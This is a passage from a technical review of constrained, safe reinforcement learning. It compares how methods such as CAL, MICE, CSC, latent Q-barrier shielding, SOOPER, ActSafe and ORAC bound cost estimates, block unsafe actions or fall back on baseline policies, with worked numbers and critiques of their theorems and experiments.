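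The bound restricts which policies the agent may use. A policy with a true cost of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 between critics has an upper bound of 10.5 at k = 0.5, so under a limit of 10 the agent rejects it and gives up any extra reward it would bring. Wu and colleagues found that a larger k generally lowered the cost, but that too large a k limited the reward. With k = 0, the agent violated the limit much more often, and on two of the navigation tasks it never learned to meet the limit.

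Overestimating cost can keep an agent from a safe solution. In the guarded maze, the long path has a cost of 4, below the limit of 5. McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC failed to settle on this path in four of ten runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time. They attribute this to overestimates of the path's cost.

CAL's second component, the augmented Lagrangian, is meant to reduce the critics' disagreement, so that the margin shrinks and the agent can use more of its budget. It adds a squared penalty for distance from the limit, which in practice replaces λ with

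max(0, λ + κ × (upper bound − d))

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, κ = 10 and a limit of 10, the weight on cost is 10 when the upper bound is 10.5, 3 when it is 9.8, and zero when it is 9.5 or lower. An ordinary multiplier would need many updates to change that much. The faster response keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. The agent then collects more data near the policy it will finally use, and the critics agree more closely there.

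Wu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough κ, the updates to the policy and multiplier settle near a locally optimal policy, but not that the critics become accurate as they come to agree. Their results on a hopping task are encouraging, since the upper bound started above the true cost and approached it as the standard deviation fell towards zero. On a navigation task where costs were sparse (zero at most steps), the bound did not exceed the true cost early in training, because the critics had not yet learned where the costs were.

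### How CAL has held up

In the original experiments, CAL learned faster than three other off-policy methods and broke the cost limit less during training. It matched the reward of on-policy methods with far fewer samples. Part of its speed came from updating its networks 20 times per environment step, which is usually risky because errors build up. When Wu and colleagues also gave the other off-policy methods more updates, those methods earned more reward but did not meet the limit any better.

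Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The agent had to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment, and it could change its policy only once a week. In the last week, CAL brought in the highest payments and missed 17.3% of the targets, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the four other methods. The upper bound evidently did not ensure that the limit held.

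When Li and colleagues compared CAL with newer methods in 2026, they had to reduce its updates per step from 20 to one. Wu and colleagues had used a robot's speed as the cost in their running tasks, which gives the critics information at every step. Li and colleagues instead used a cost of 1 above the speed limit and 0 below it. With this sparser signal, 20 updates per step quickly made CAL too cautious to earn much reward.

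They also tested it in simulated traffic, with 2,000 test drives per scenario. CAL had 186 collisions when overtaking, 23 at an intersection and 36 at a T-junction, while a simpler agent with a Lagrange multiplier had 194, 33 and 55. The newest method, COX-Q by Li and colleagues, had roughly half as many collisions as CAL. But during training, CAL had the fewest collisions and other unsafe events of all five methods in every scenario. Each method had only one training run, so small differences mean little. Sparse costs remain a problem for newer methods too. Li and colleagues traced COX-Q's early violations in navigation tasks to underestimated cost.

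### A memory of unsafe states

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), by Gao and colleagues, raises the estimate near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. The agent stores these unsafe states in compressed form and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in memory. Each comparison gives a similarity of

0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

The intrinsic cost is an artificial cost that the agent adds to the real one, equal to the square root of the summed similarities. It is 3.2 for a state identical to all ten neighbours, 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from all ten, and 0.1 for a state at a distance of 1. Gao and colleagues then rescale these values for training. Unlike CAL's margin, the intrinsic cost is included in the training targets, so it also raises the estimates for states that lead towards danger.

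To keep this from going too far, MICE multiplies the intrinsic cost by a correction factor that follows the measured bias. After each update the new factor is

γⁿ × (old factor − α × bias / intrinsic cost)

or zero if the result is negative. Here n is the number of updates so far, α is the learning rate, and the bias is the estimated cost minus the observed cost of recent runs. Ignoring γⁿ for the moment, suppose the old factor is 1, α is 0.1 and the intrinsic cost is 0.5. If the estimate is 2 too low, the factor rises to 1.4. If it is 2 too high, the factor falls to 0.6.

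The term γⁿ makes the correction fade even if the bias remains. With γ = 0.99, γⁿ is 0.0066 after 500 updates. Gao and colleagues include the term to prove that the estimates converge to the true optimal cost values in problems small enough to store every value in a table. The proof works because the intrinsic cost eventually disappears. If underestimation persisted or returned late in training, the formula as written would barely correct it.

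A second theorem bounds how far a policy update can exceed the cost limit. This bound is lower than the one for an earlier method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by the total discounted intrinsic cost. At the experiments' settings, it still allows an overshoot of 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage, which measures how much worse the new policy's actions are than the old policy's in the worst state. If that advantage is only 0.1, the cost can exceed its limit of 25 by up to 140.

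The evidence for MICE therefore comes from its experiments. Gao and colleagues trained it on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, for 10 million steps, with six runs per method. The cost limit was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. On the running tasks, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training and earned more reward than two methods designed for zero violations. On the navigation tasks, it exceeded the cost limit much less than the other methods did, with similar or better reward. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without final numbers. MICE's cost estimates were clearly higher than those of the other methods, and the bias in MICE's estimates approached zero.

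Two further tests suggest that where the cost is added matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. Using the larger of two cost critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, probably because the critics' errors were still correlated.

### What each remedy misses

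CAL raises a cost estimate where critics disagree, and MICE raises it where the agent has met danger before. These are often different places.

| Situation | CAL | MICE |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar area, critics disagree, no similar state in memory | Raises the estimate | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Site of past collisions, critics agree on too low a cost | Leaves it almost unchanged | Raises the estimate |
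| New kind of hazard, critics agree on too low a cost | Leaves it almost unchanged | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Well-known safe state that resembles an unsafe one | Leaves it almost unchanged | Raises it, perhaps needlessly |

Suppose the cost limit is 10, an action's true cost is 12 and the critics' average estimate is 8. In an unfamiliar corridor where the critics' standard deviation is 5, CAL's upper bound is 10.5, which is over the limit. MICE has nothing in memory there, so its estimate stays at 8. At a corner where the robot has often collided, the standard deviation may be only 0.2, so CAL's bound is 8.1, which is under the limit. If the intrinsic cost along the way adds 3, MICE's estimate is 11, which is over it.

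MICE uses observed costs, which can reveal an error that all critics share. But it can identify a hazard only after the agent has incurred a cost there, which is unacceptable if the first accident is serious. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive. They also note that their simulated costs are free of noise. With noisy costs, a single false reading could mark a safe state as dangerous, so they propose storing states by their expected cumulative cost instead.

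MICE's memory holds unsafe states from the previous round of data collection, so it also has less in it when the agent has behaved safely. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. A safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes the estimate of what is safe less accurate and eventually makes the policy less safe. CAL also depends on violations, since its critics need examples of cost, but it can still respond when its critics' estimates differ in an area where no violation has occurred yet.

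No direct comparison shows which remedy works better. Gao and colleagues did not test MICE against CAL, and Li and colleagues did not include MICE in their tests of CAL. The original MICE is on-policy and CAL is off-policy, so comparing them directly would mix the effect of the remedy with that of the learning method. Li and colleagues think the memory could in principle work in an off-policy agent, where it could be combined with an upper bound.

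Research on offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset, has already moved in this direction. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses an ensemble's upper cost bound, as CAL does, even though this leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) covers both kinds of gap by training the cost critic to give high values to known unsafe actions and to actions unlike those in the data. The training requires only that the average of these values reach a chosen threshold, so the estimate for a single dangerous action can still be too low.

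## Blocking an action or falling back on a known safe policy

CAL and MICE change which actions the agent learns to prefer, but the learned policy can still propose a dangerous action. The agent can also use a cost bound to test each proposed action just before taking it.

### The test and its two errors

The agent subtracts the cost it has already incurred in the episode from the limit d, which gives its remaining budget. It allows the proposed action if

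estimated cost value + β × uncertainty ≤ remaining budget

If the action fails the test, the agent can draw another action from its policy and test that one, take the action with the lowest cost estimate, or hand control to a safe baseline policy.

Such a test can block an action that would have stayed within the budget, or pass one that exceeds it. The width multiplier β sets the balance between these two mistakes. Suppose the remaining budget is 6, a safe action has a true cost value of 5, and an unsafe action has one of 7. Suppose also that the estimates are right on average and that their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation the agent knows.

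| Standard deviation | β | Blocks the safe action | Passes the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 69% | 7% |
| 2 | 2 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.003% |

Only better estimates reduce both errors. With the smaller standard deviation, the safe action's true cost is exactly two standard deviations below the budget, so β = 2 still blocks it half the time.

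Repeated draws weaken the test, because an agent that keeps drawing until an action passes is partly selecting for actions whose cost its critic underestimates. With a standard deviation of 2 and β = 1, an unsafe action passes 7% of the time. If every available action has a true cost of 7 and the errors are independent, there is a 50% chance that at least one of ten draws passes, and at least one of 100 almost certainly does. Similar actions usually share much of their error, so the effect is smaller in practice.

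Whether an action passes the test also depends on what the agent would do afterwards. Suppose an action costs 1 and leads to a state from which the agent's own policy would incur a further cost of 8, while a safe baseline would incur only 3. With a remaining budget of 6, the action fails if the agent continues with its own policy (a total of 9) and passes if the baseline takes over (a total of 4). Testing with the baseline allows more exploration, provided the agent switches to it in time.

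### A critic trained to overestimate failure

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks in which the only cost is a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling. A failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the expected cost of an episode is the probability of failure. The paper's method, CSC, trains a single critic to overestimate this probability and has no separate uncertainty estimate.

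The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for fixed datasets that makes reward estimates too low. CSC reverses the sign. Its training minimises

α × (average estimate for actions in the data − average estimate for actions the policy would choose) + ½ × (squared distance from the Bellman target)

The last part is ordinary critic training. The part with α pushes estimates up for the actions the current policy favours and down for the actions in the data. If the critic can fit every action separately, the minimum lies at

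estimate = Bellman target + α × (policy's probability of the action / its frequency in the data − 1)

Bharadhwaj and colleagues set α to 0.5. If the policy now chooses an action twice as often as it appears in the data, the estimate rises by 0.5, a large change for a probability. If the policy chooses it half as often, the estimate falls by 0.25. The critic therefore overestimates the probability of failure on average over the policy's choices, but can underestimate it for a single action. If the policy has not changed since the agent collected the data, this term does not change the estimate.

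Before each step, the agent draws an action and takes it if the critic's estimate is at most

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the failure probability that the user permits. In the main experiments χ is 0.03 and γ is 0.99, so after a period with no failures the threshold is 0.0003. If more than 3% of recent episodes ended in failure, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass. After 100 unsuccessful draws, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate, even though it failed the test. Because of the selection bias described in the previous section, the lowest of 100 independent estimates for equally dangerous actions is on average 2.5 standard deviations too low.

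Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy has a failure probability of at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2η) × γ × A / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the critic's average overestimate, η limits how far one update can change the policy, and A is the largest average cost advantage in any state. At the experiments' settings (η = 0.01), the last term is A multiplied by 1,400, the same factor as in the theorem for MICE. The only limit on A known in advance is 2, so this term can reach 2,800. Δ would have to exceed 28 to cancel it, which is impossible because the critic's estimates cannot go above 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the failure probability at these settings.

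Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks: steering a point robot around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block with the arm without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs. CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. One competing method, which judged safety by the disagreement of 20 critics, also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, but CSC got there much earlier in training.

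It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the overestimation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, although the formula makes the overestimate a hundred times larger at α = 5 than at α = 0.05. CSC's resampling rule and Lagrange multiplier may explain much of the advantage.

Stricter values of χ reduced failures and slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to errors in the critic early in training, and the failure rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable in this setting, because the agent learns what is dangerous only by failing. A much larger overestimate would not help, because the agent would find no action that passes and would have to stop. The limit of 100 draws prevents this, but it breaks the theorem's conditions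 in early training.

### Comparing the highest critic with the remaining budget

CSC limits a failure probability, so its threshold does not depend on costs incurred earlier in the same episode. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests actions against a budget that shrinks as costs occur. The agent's network weights stay fixed after training. It adapts to a new task through in-context learning, which means it takes the record of its earlier episodes on that task as an additional input.

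Four cost critics, trained in advance, use the same record. The barrier value of an action is

remaining budget − highest of the four cost estimates

A positive value means that all four critics' cost estimates for the action are within the budget. A strict version of the shield removes every action with a negative value and, if this would remove them all, takes the action with the lowest estimate. Kwon and colleagues mostly use a softer version, which multiplies an action's weight by exp(−x), where x is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the budget. An excess of 1 reduces the weight to 37% of its original value, and an excess of 3 reduces it to 5%.

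For robots with continuous actions, the soft shield draws eight candidates from the policy and chooses among them according to these weights. If seven candidates exceed the budget by 1 and one stays within it, the agent still takes an over-budget action 72% of the time. If all eight exceed the budget by the same amount, the shield has no effect. The weights also depend on the unit of cost, since a unit that doubles every cost also doubles every excess over the budget. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version because it avoids hard decisions based on small errors. In most of their tasks, the two versions gave similar reward and cost.

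They tested the shield on 100 new tasks in each of five environments. In three environments, the goals and obstacles had moved from the centre of the area to its edges, and the agent could not sense them from a distance. In the other two, simulated animals had to run at target speeds not used in training. The last column of the table, a diagnostic of the critics, gives the share of cases in which the highest estimate was at least as large as the immediate cost plus the estimated cost from the next state.

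| Environment | Average cost without shield | With shield | Condition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 1.66 | 0.87 | 72% |
| Point robot | 4.0 | 2.99 | 90% |
| Car | 2.95 | 2.37 | 90% |
| Running "cheetah" | 1.84 | 0.35 | 71% |
| Running "ant" | 1.34 | 0.34 | 90% |

(For the point robot and the car, the costs leave out the first episodes, in which the shielded agent had the higher cost.)

A true upper bound on future cost should satisfy the condition at every step. The highest estimate from four critics violated it in 10% to 30% of cases. The check compares the critics' estimates with their own later estimates rather than with the actual future cost, so it does not measure coverage.

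The theorem for the shield depends on this condition. Kwon and colleagues prove that the barrier value at the next step is at least the current value minus two errors: the amount by which the critic fails the condition, and the critic's sensitivity multiplied by the error in the predicted next state. They state that this does not guarantee safety over a whole episode, where the errors add up. In the dark room, the measured sensitivity of 229 and the prediction error of 0.0025 give an error of 0.58 per step. Over 30 steps, this error alone would allow an overshoot of 17, more than the largest budget tested there, which was 15.

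The shield still raised the mean return, from 0.62 to 0.90 in the dark room and from 248 to 324 for the ant. The agent stayed within most of the budgets tested and exceeded only those close to zero.

Blocking too many actions can reduce return, as in the cheetah environment, where it fell from 253 to 154. The unshielded agent's average cost there was 1.84, already below the average budget of 2.5 in a test where budgets ranged from 0 to 5. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was too cautious because the model's prediction error was the largest of the five environments. But the critics there were also the least sensitive to such errors. The product of prediction error and sensitivity was 0.04, the smallest in any of the environments, so the explanation is doubtful.

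### A set of plausible models

A critic learns long-run cost from its own estimates, so every critic can miss the same hazard. An agent can instead bound the cost using a model of the environment. It learns to predict the next state and simulates many steps to calculate the long-run cost. It can then calculate how high the cost would be if the predictions were wrong in the worst possible way.

In SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, the model gives a mean prediction μ(s,a) for the next state and an uncertainty σ(s,a). A model f is plausible if

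|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β σ(s,a) for every state and action

After each episode, the agent computes new intervals and keeps only the models that satisfy both these and all earlier intervals, so the set never grows. The pessimistic cost value of an action is the highest expected cost, under any model in the set, of taking that action and then following the safe baseline policy. If the set contains the true environment, this value is at least as high as the true cost value.

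Nobody can compute this maximum in a realistic task, because it requires a search over all functions in the set. SOOPER replaces it with a penalty. The agent simulates the baseline with the mean model μ alone and adds up

cost + λ × σ(s,a)

at every step, discounted as usual. States where the model is uncertain therefore look expensive. Ordinary critic training can estimate this sum, with no search for the worst model. If the agent also has to learn the immediate cost, it uses an upper bound on that as well.

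### The switching rule

At step t, the learned policy proposes an action. The agent allows it if

discounted cost so far + γ^t × pessimistic cost value < d

and otherwise hands control to the baseline. Suppose d is 10, γ is 0.9, and the first action cost 4. At the next step, where t = 1, an action with a pessimistic cost value of 6 gives 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, so the agent takes it. A value of 7 gives 4 + 0.9 × 7 = 10.3, and the baseline takes over.

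The highest value that still passes at this point is 6.7. If the cost so far is still 4 at step 10, this maximum is 17.2, because the rule limits the discounted sum and later costs count for less. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measure safety by the undiscounted sum, which is stricter for the same limit.

When an action passes the test, enough budget remains for the baseline to finish the episode. In the example, 9.4 includes the cost of switching to the baseline straight after the action, so if the next proposal fails, the agent can still switch without exceeding the budget. Wendl and colleagues use this to prove their safety theorem, which states that if the model is well calibrated, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected cost stays within d in every episode. The proof also requires the baseline to keep control until the episode ends, but the rule as printed repeats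 the test at every step.

The argument works when each action has only one possible outcome, but it can fail when chance affects the next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state from which the baseline costs 5 or one from which it costs 14 (ignoring discounting). The average is 9.5, so the action passes the test under a limit of 10. In the bad state the agent falls back on the baseline and incurs 14. In the good state the test applies the full limit again and allows, for example, an action with a cost value of 9.8. The expected total is then 11.9, which exceeds the limit even though every estimate was exact. The proof averages the baseline's cost over both states, but the agent uses the baseline only in the bad one. The possible size of the excess depends on how much outcomes vary by chance at each step.

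### The penalty in the theorem and in the experiments

The theorem requires a penalty weight of

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × β × (1 + √m) / R

where C is the largest possible cost of a step (or the kernel's maximum, if that is larger), m is the number of state variables and R is the standard deviation of the noise in the environment. Like DOPE's factor H, C/(1 − γ) is the largest possible cost still to come. The noise R appears in the denominator because it blurs the next state anyway, which makes a small shift in the prediction less important.

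For γ = 0.99, C = 1, β = 2, four state variables and R = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. If the model is already good, with an uncertainty of 0.01 (one tenth of the noise), the penalty is 59 per step, although a step can cost at most 1. Over a long episode, the discounted penalties add up to 5,940, while the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. Bringing the total penalty below 10 would require an uncertainty of about 0.00002. In a Gaussian process without data from neighbouring points, that would take roughly 140 million measurements in one place.

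For a very long time, an agent with this penalty would hand control to the baseline at the first step of every episode, much as DOPE does in its baseline phase. It would still learn something, because the theory assumes that the baseline chooses its actions with some randomness and so occasionally tries the actions the learned policy would choose.

In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state, and the standard deviation of their predictions serves as σ. As with ensembles of critics, no formula gives β, so λ must be tuned. Wendl and colleagues tried several values on a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a marked range. Larger values kept the cost within the limit more consistently but gave slightly less reward. The theorem explains why a penalty on model uncertainty makes sense, but the evidence for the size of the penalty comes from these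 tests.

### Learning to need the baseline less

The switching rule keeps the agent cautious but does not by itself teach it to stay within the budget. SOOPER therefore trains the learned policy in simulation, where each run ends as soon as the rule would switch to the baseline. The agent then receives only the lower bound on the baseline's reward, so it learns to stay within the budget wherever doing so yields more reward. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, and the resulting data shrink the penalty.

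When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high on the pole task and in a simulated car race because the agent no longer learned that some of its plans would trigger the baseline. With the early endings, the agent used the baseline less and less often during training. In another test, they kept the switching rule but trained the policy with a standard algorithm for constrained problems. This version was also safe, but it learned more slowly and ended with less reward.

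They prove that the regret after N episodes grows no faster than Γ^3.5 × √N, where Γ is again the information capacity. The bound on regret per episode therefore goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Very smooth kernels satisfy this condition, but many kernels for rougher functions do not.

The main simulations covered five tasks, including walking, navigation and car racing. In each, Wendl and colleagues trained a baseline in a simulator with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then let the agent learn with the right physics. They compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same baseline. SOOPER was the only one that stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed safe on the same task. A method counted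 as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was within the limit, so individual episodes may have exceeded it.

Several variations gave similar results:

- **Random disturbances.** The agent stayed safe when Wendl and colleagues added noise of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise.
- **Camera images.** On the pole task, the agent also met the limit when it had only small greyscale images as input.
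- **Baselines of different quality.** Three baselines with different levels of caution led to about the same final reward on a navigation task.
- **A baseline from recorded data.** On another navigation task, a baseline trained on two million recorded steps also kept the agent safe, and SOOPER earned more reward than the other methods.

The quality of the baseline affects how fast the agent learns. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. Both agents they compared met the limit, but the one that could fall back on a policy trained for the larger goal learned much faster than the one whose fallback was to brake.

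SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, with delays in its motors and position measurements. The baseline policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the baseline. The result was similar with a baseline trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could make some light contact and still stay within the limit.

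These results are good evidence that the complete system works on such tasks, but not that its cost bounds are accurate, because a cautious baseline and a large penalty could keep the car safe even if the estimated uncertainty were wrong.

### Exploring first and earning reward later

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) also uses a learned model with calibrated uncertainty, but applies the pessimistic test to whole policies. A policy is in the safe set if it meets the cost limit under every plausible model. At first, the agent ignores reward and chooses policies from this set that lead it to where the model is most uncertain. As the model improves, more policies pass the test. Once the set is large enough, the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward.

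*ActSafe*, by As and colleagues, proves that the agent stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. Wendl and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *ActSafe*, object that the guarantee of near-optimality covers only the final policy. Suppose the best safe policy earns 100 per episode. An agent that earns nothing for 200 episodes and 95 in each of the next 800 ends up only 5 short per episode, but it has lost 24,000 in total. SOOPER's regret bound counts all of these losses.

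The switching rule also permits episodes that a test of whole policies would rule out. Under such a test, a policy with a pessimistic cost of 14 and a limit of 10 is outside the safe set, so the agent may not run it at all. SOOPER can follow that policy and collect data for as long as the baseline could still finish the episode within the limit. However, reward-free exploration can be better if the user cares only about the final policy or wants to use the same model for several tasks. An agent that pursues reward from the start may neglect regions that matter only for a later task.

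### What the agent must have before it starts

| Method | Required at the start |
|---|---|
| CSC | A signal when a failure occurs, and tolerance for some failures |
| Latent Q-Barrier | Training on many related tasks, with observed costs |
| SOOPER | A calibrated model, known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a baseline that is safe under every plausible model |
| *ActSafe* | A calibrated model, similar smoothness conditions, and at least one policy that passes the pessimistic test |

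CSC requires the least knowledge but allows failures. Even so, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the walking robot a controller that could already keep it standing. The latent Q-Barrier moves the dangerous part of learning to earlier tasks, where the agent has to incur costs so the critics can learn from them. Incurring those costs is acceptable in a simulator, but the critics then have to work in an environment they were not trained on.

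For SOOPER, the first set of plausible models has to contain the real environment before the agent has collected any data there. If the models come from a simulator, someone has to specify a limit on how far the simulator can be from reality. A limit that is too small can make the baseline unsafe from the first episode, and one that is too large may leave no policy that is safe under every model. Wendl and colleagues point to methods that recalibrate the model's intervals after training, but these need data from the environment.

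The baseline must also handle states it would never enter by itself, because the proof of near-optimal reward assumes that it incurs no more cost from any state than the best policy would. A baseline that drives slowly may stay within the cost limit from every starting point and still be unable to control a car at high speed. In that case, according to Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those from which the baseline can still recover, so the agent will not learn the fastest safe route if it requires a speed that the baseline cannot handle.

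## Exploring with the optimistic side of the cost bound

An agent that chooses actions using the upper cost bound may never try a safe action whose cost it overestimates. Some researchers therefore let the agent explore using the lower bound, the lowest plausible cost given its critics' estimates.

### A safe route and a dangerous one with the same bound

In the guarded maze, suppose the limit of 5 applies to the average cost over the worst 5% of runs. Only the long path, with its fixed cost of 4, meets this limit. If an agent has rarely taken the long path, its critics might predict a cost of 6 there, with a standard deviation of 1. With a width multiplier of 2, the upper bound is 8 and the lower bound is 4. An agent that relies on the mean or the upper bound avoids both paths and never reaches the goal. One that relies on the lower bound tries the long path, and its critics learn the true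 cost.

Suppose the maze also has an unexplored corridor with a true cost of 20, and the critics again predict 6 with a standard deviation of 1. Its lower bound is 4 too, so the agent tries it just as readily. If the critics need ten visits to correct their estimate, the agent overshoots the limit by 10 × 15 = 150. In a simulator, this does little harm compared with the benefit of finding a route the agent can use for the rest of training. It does much more harm if every visit damages a robot, and a large building may have many such corridors.

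Neural network critics increase the risk because they often underestimate cost, which Gao and colleagues identify as a key cause of violations during training. Subtracting a margin lowers the estimate further.

For small problems, theory supports optimism as long as some violations are acceptable. The agent of Efroni and colleagues plans in the most favourable of the models that fit its data. If the true model is one of them, any policy that meets the cost limit in reality also meets it in at least one of these models, so the agent always has a plan to follow and needs no safe baseline. Their Lagrangian variants are closer to how neural network agents learn, but for these they prove their square-root bound on overshoot only for a signed total, in which episodes under the limit can cancel episodes over it. Neither result covers an ensemble of critics.

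### Shifting each action towards a higher bound

The main method for exploring with optimistic bounds in continuous control was first developed for problems with a reward but no cost. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes two weaknesses of soft actor-critic. First, its policy learns from the lower of two reward estimates and can settle on an action where this lower bound has a false peak. As the policy narrows around the peak, the agent stops sampling the actions that would reveal the mistake. Second, the policy samples equally on both sides of its average action, although earlier versions have often explored one side already.

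Their agent, Optimistic Actor-Critic, has two policies. The learned policy still trains on the lower bound. A separate exploration policy, which the agent computes afresh at every step and uses only to choose actions, moves the average action towards a higher upper bound. As before, that bound is the mean of the two critics' predictions plus β times their standard deviation, which is half the difference between them. The shift is

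exploration mean = learned mean + √(2δ) × Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

The gradient g measures how fast the upper bound rises as each part of the action changes, and Σ is the learned policy's covariance, which the shift leaves unchanged. The constant δ limits how much the exploration policy can differ from the learned policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

When the action is a single number, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that raises the bound, however steep the slope. With δ = 0.5, that is one standard deviation. When an action has several parts, the shift is larger in the parts the policy varies more. For example, if steering has a standard deviation of 0.3 and throttle 0.1, and the bound rises equally fast with both, then δ = 0.5 shifts steering by 0.28 and throttle by 0.03.

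Ciosek and colleagues give several reasons for limiting the divergence. The learned policy trains on the data that the exploration policy collects, and training can become unstable if the two policies differ too much. A very different action is also more likely to end the episode in disaster. Finally, the gradient describes the bound accurately only near the current action.

The shift follows the slope of the bound, so only uncertainty that varies between actions affects the shift's direction. If the spread of the critics' estimates is the same for all nearby actions, the upper bound rises in the same direction as the mean, and β has no effect on the shift.

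On a simulated humanoid, the hardest task tested, Optimistic Actor-Critic reached a return of 5,033 ± 147, compared with 4,586 ± 117 for soft actor-critic (90% confidence intervals). On simpler robots the gains were smaller or unclear. Ciosek and colleagues also tested a version that shifted actions towards a higher lower bound. It did worse than the optimistic version on the humanoid, but about as well or only slightly worse on the other tasks. On those tasks, any benefit therefore came mostly from shifting the actions, whichever bound was used, rather than from optimism.

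### Adding cost to the shift

ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), by McCarthy and colleagues, applies the same idea to problems with a cost limit. Its exploration policy shifts actions towards higher values of

upper reward bound − weight × lower bound on the CVaR of cost

The agent computes the cost bound quantile by quantile across several critics, so it is optimistic about what it does not know but still pays attention to the worst runs. The reward bound is the one above. The weight on cost changes at every step:

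weight = max(0, λ + lower cost bound − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier from training. This is CAL's formula with κ = 1 and the lower bound in place of the upper one. Suppose λ is 2, the limit d is 5, and the critics predict a CVaR of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. With a width multiplier of 1, the upper bound of 8 gives a weight of 5, while the lower bound of 4 gives a weight of 1. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is 2 and the weight is zero. The agent then explores as if cost didn't matter, although its critics' average prediction is above the limit.

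McCarthy and colleagues permit a large shift at first, starting with δ = 4 and reducing it steadily to zero over training. Their printed formula uses δ in place of √(2δ), so the initial shift is four standard deviations for an action with one component. A draw from the learned policy alone would land at least that far in that direction about once in 30,000 times. The original formula, with √(2δ), gives a shift of 2.8 standard deviations, which a draw would reach about once in 400 times. A shift of four standard deviations corresponds to a divergence of 8, so the printed formula doesn't keep the divergence within δ = 4.

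ORAC trains the learned policy as WCSAC does, using neither optimistic bound, so optimism can change the policy only through the data. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a policy that is safe after training and does not guarantee safe exploration.

### ORAC in the maze, in navigation and in a building

The guarded maze is the clearest test of the argument for a lower bound. McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent ten times at each guard frequency, for 500,000 steps per run. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, ORAC settled on the long, safe path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, ORAC did so in eight runs and WCSAC in three. In total, ORAC found the safe path in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

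The paper also reports that ORAC needed fewer steps on average than WCSAC, with 230,000 against 308,000 for the more frequent guard and 263,000 against 425,000 for the rarer one. But these averages count every failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failed runs, WCSAC took about 180,000 steps with the more frequent guard, fewer than ORAC, and 250,000 with the rarer one, compared with ORAC's 204,000. In these experiments, ORAC found the safe route more reliably than WCSAC, but not always faster.

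Agents in the maze also had an incentive to explore besides optimism. In early experiments, they got stuck in a corner of the grid and did not explore the long path enough, so McCarthy and colleagues added a reward of 1 in that corner. They attribute WCSAC's failures to overestimated cost on the long path, which fits the results, but they infer this from the agents' behaviour.

In the navigation tasks, the limit on CVaR was 10 and each agent again had ten training runs. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs. The CVaR columns use the same fraction of worst episodes, either half or a quarter, as the agent's training.

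| Task | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, worst half | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
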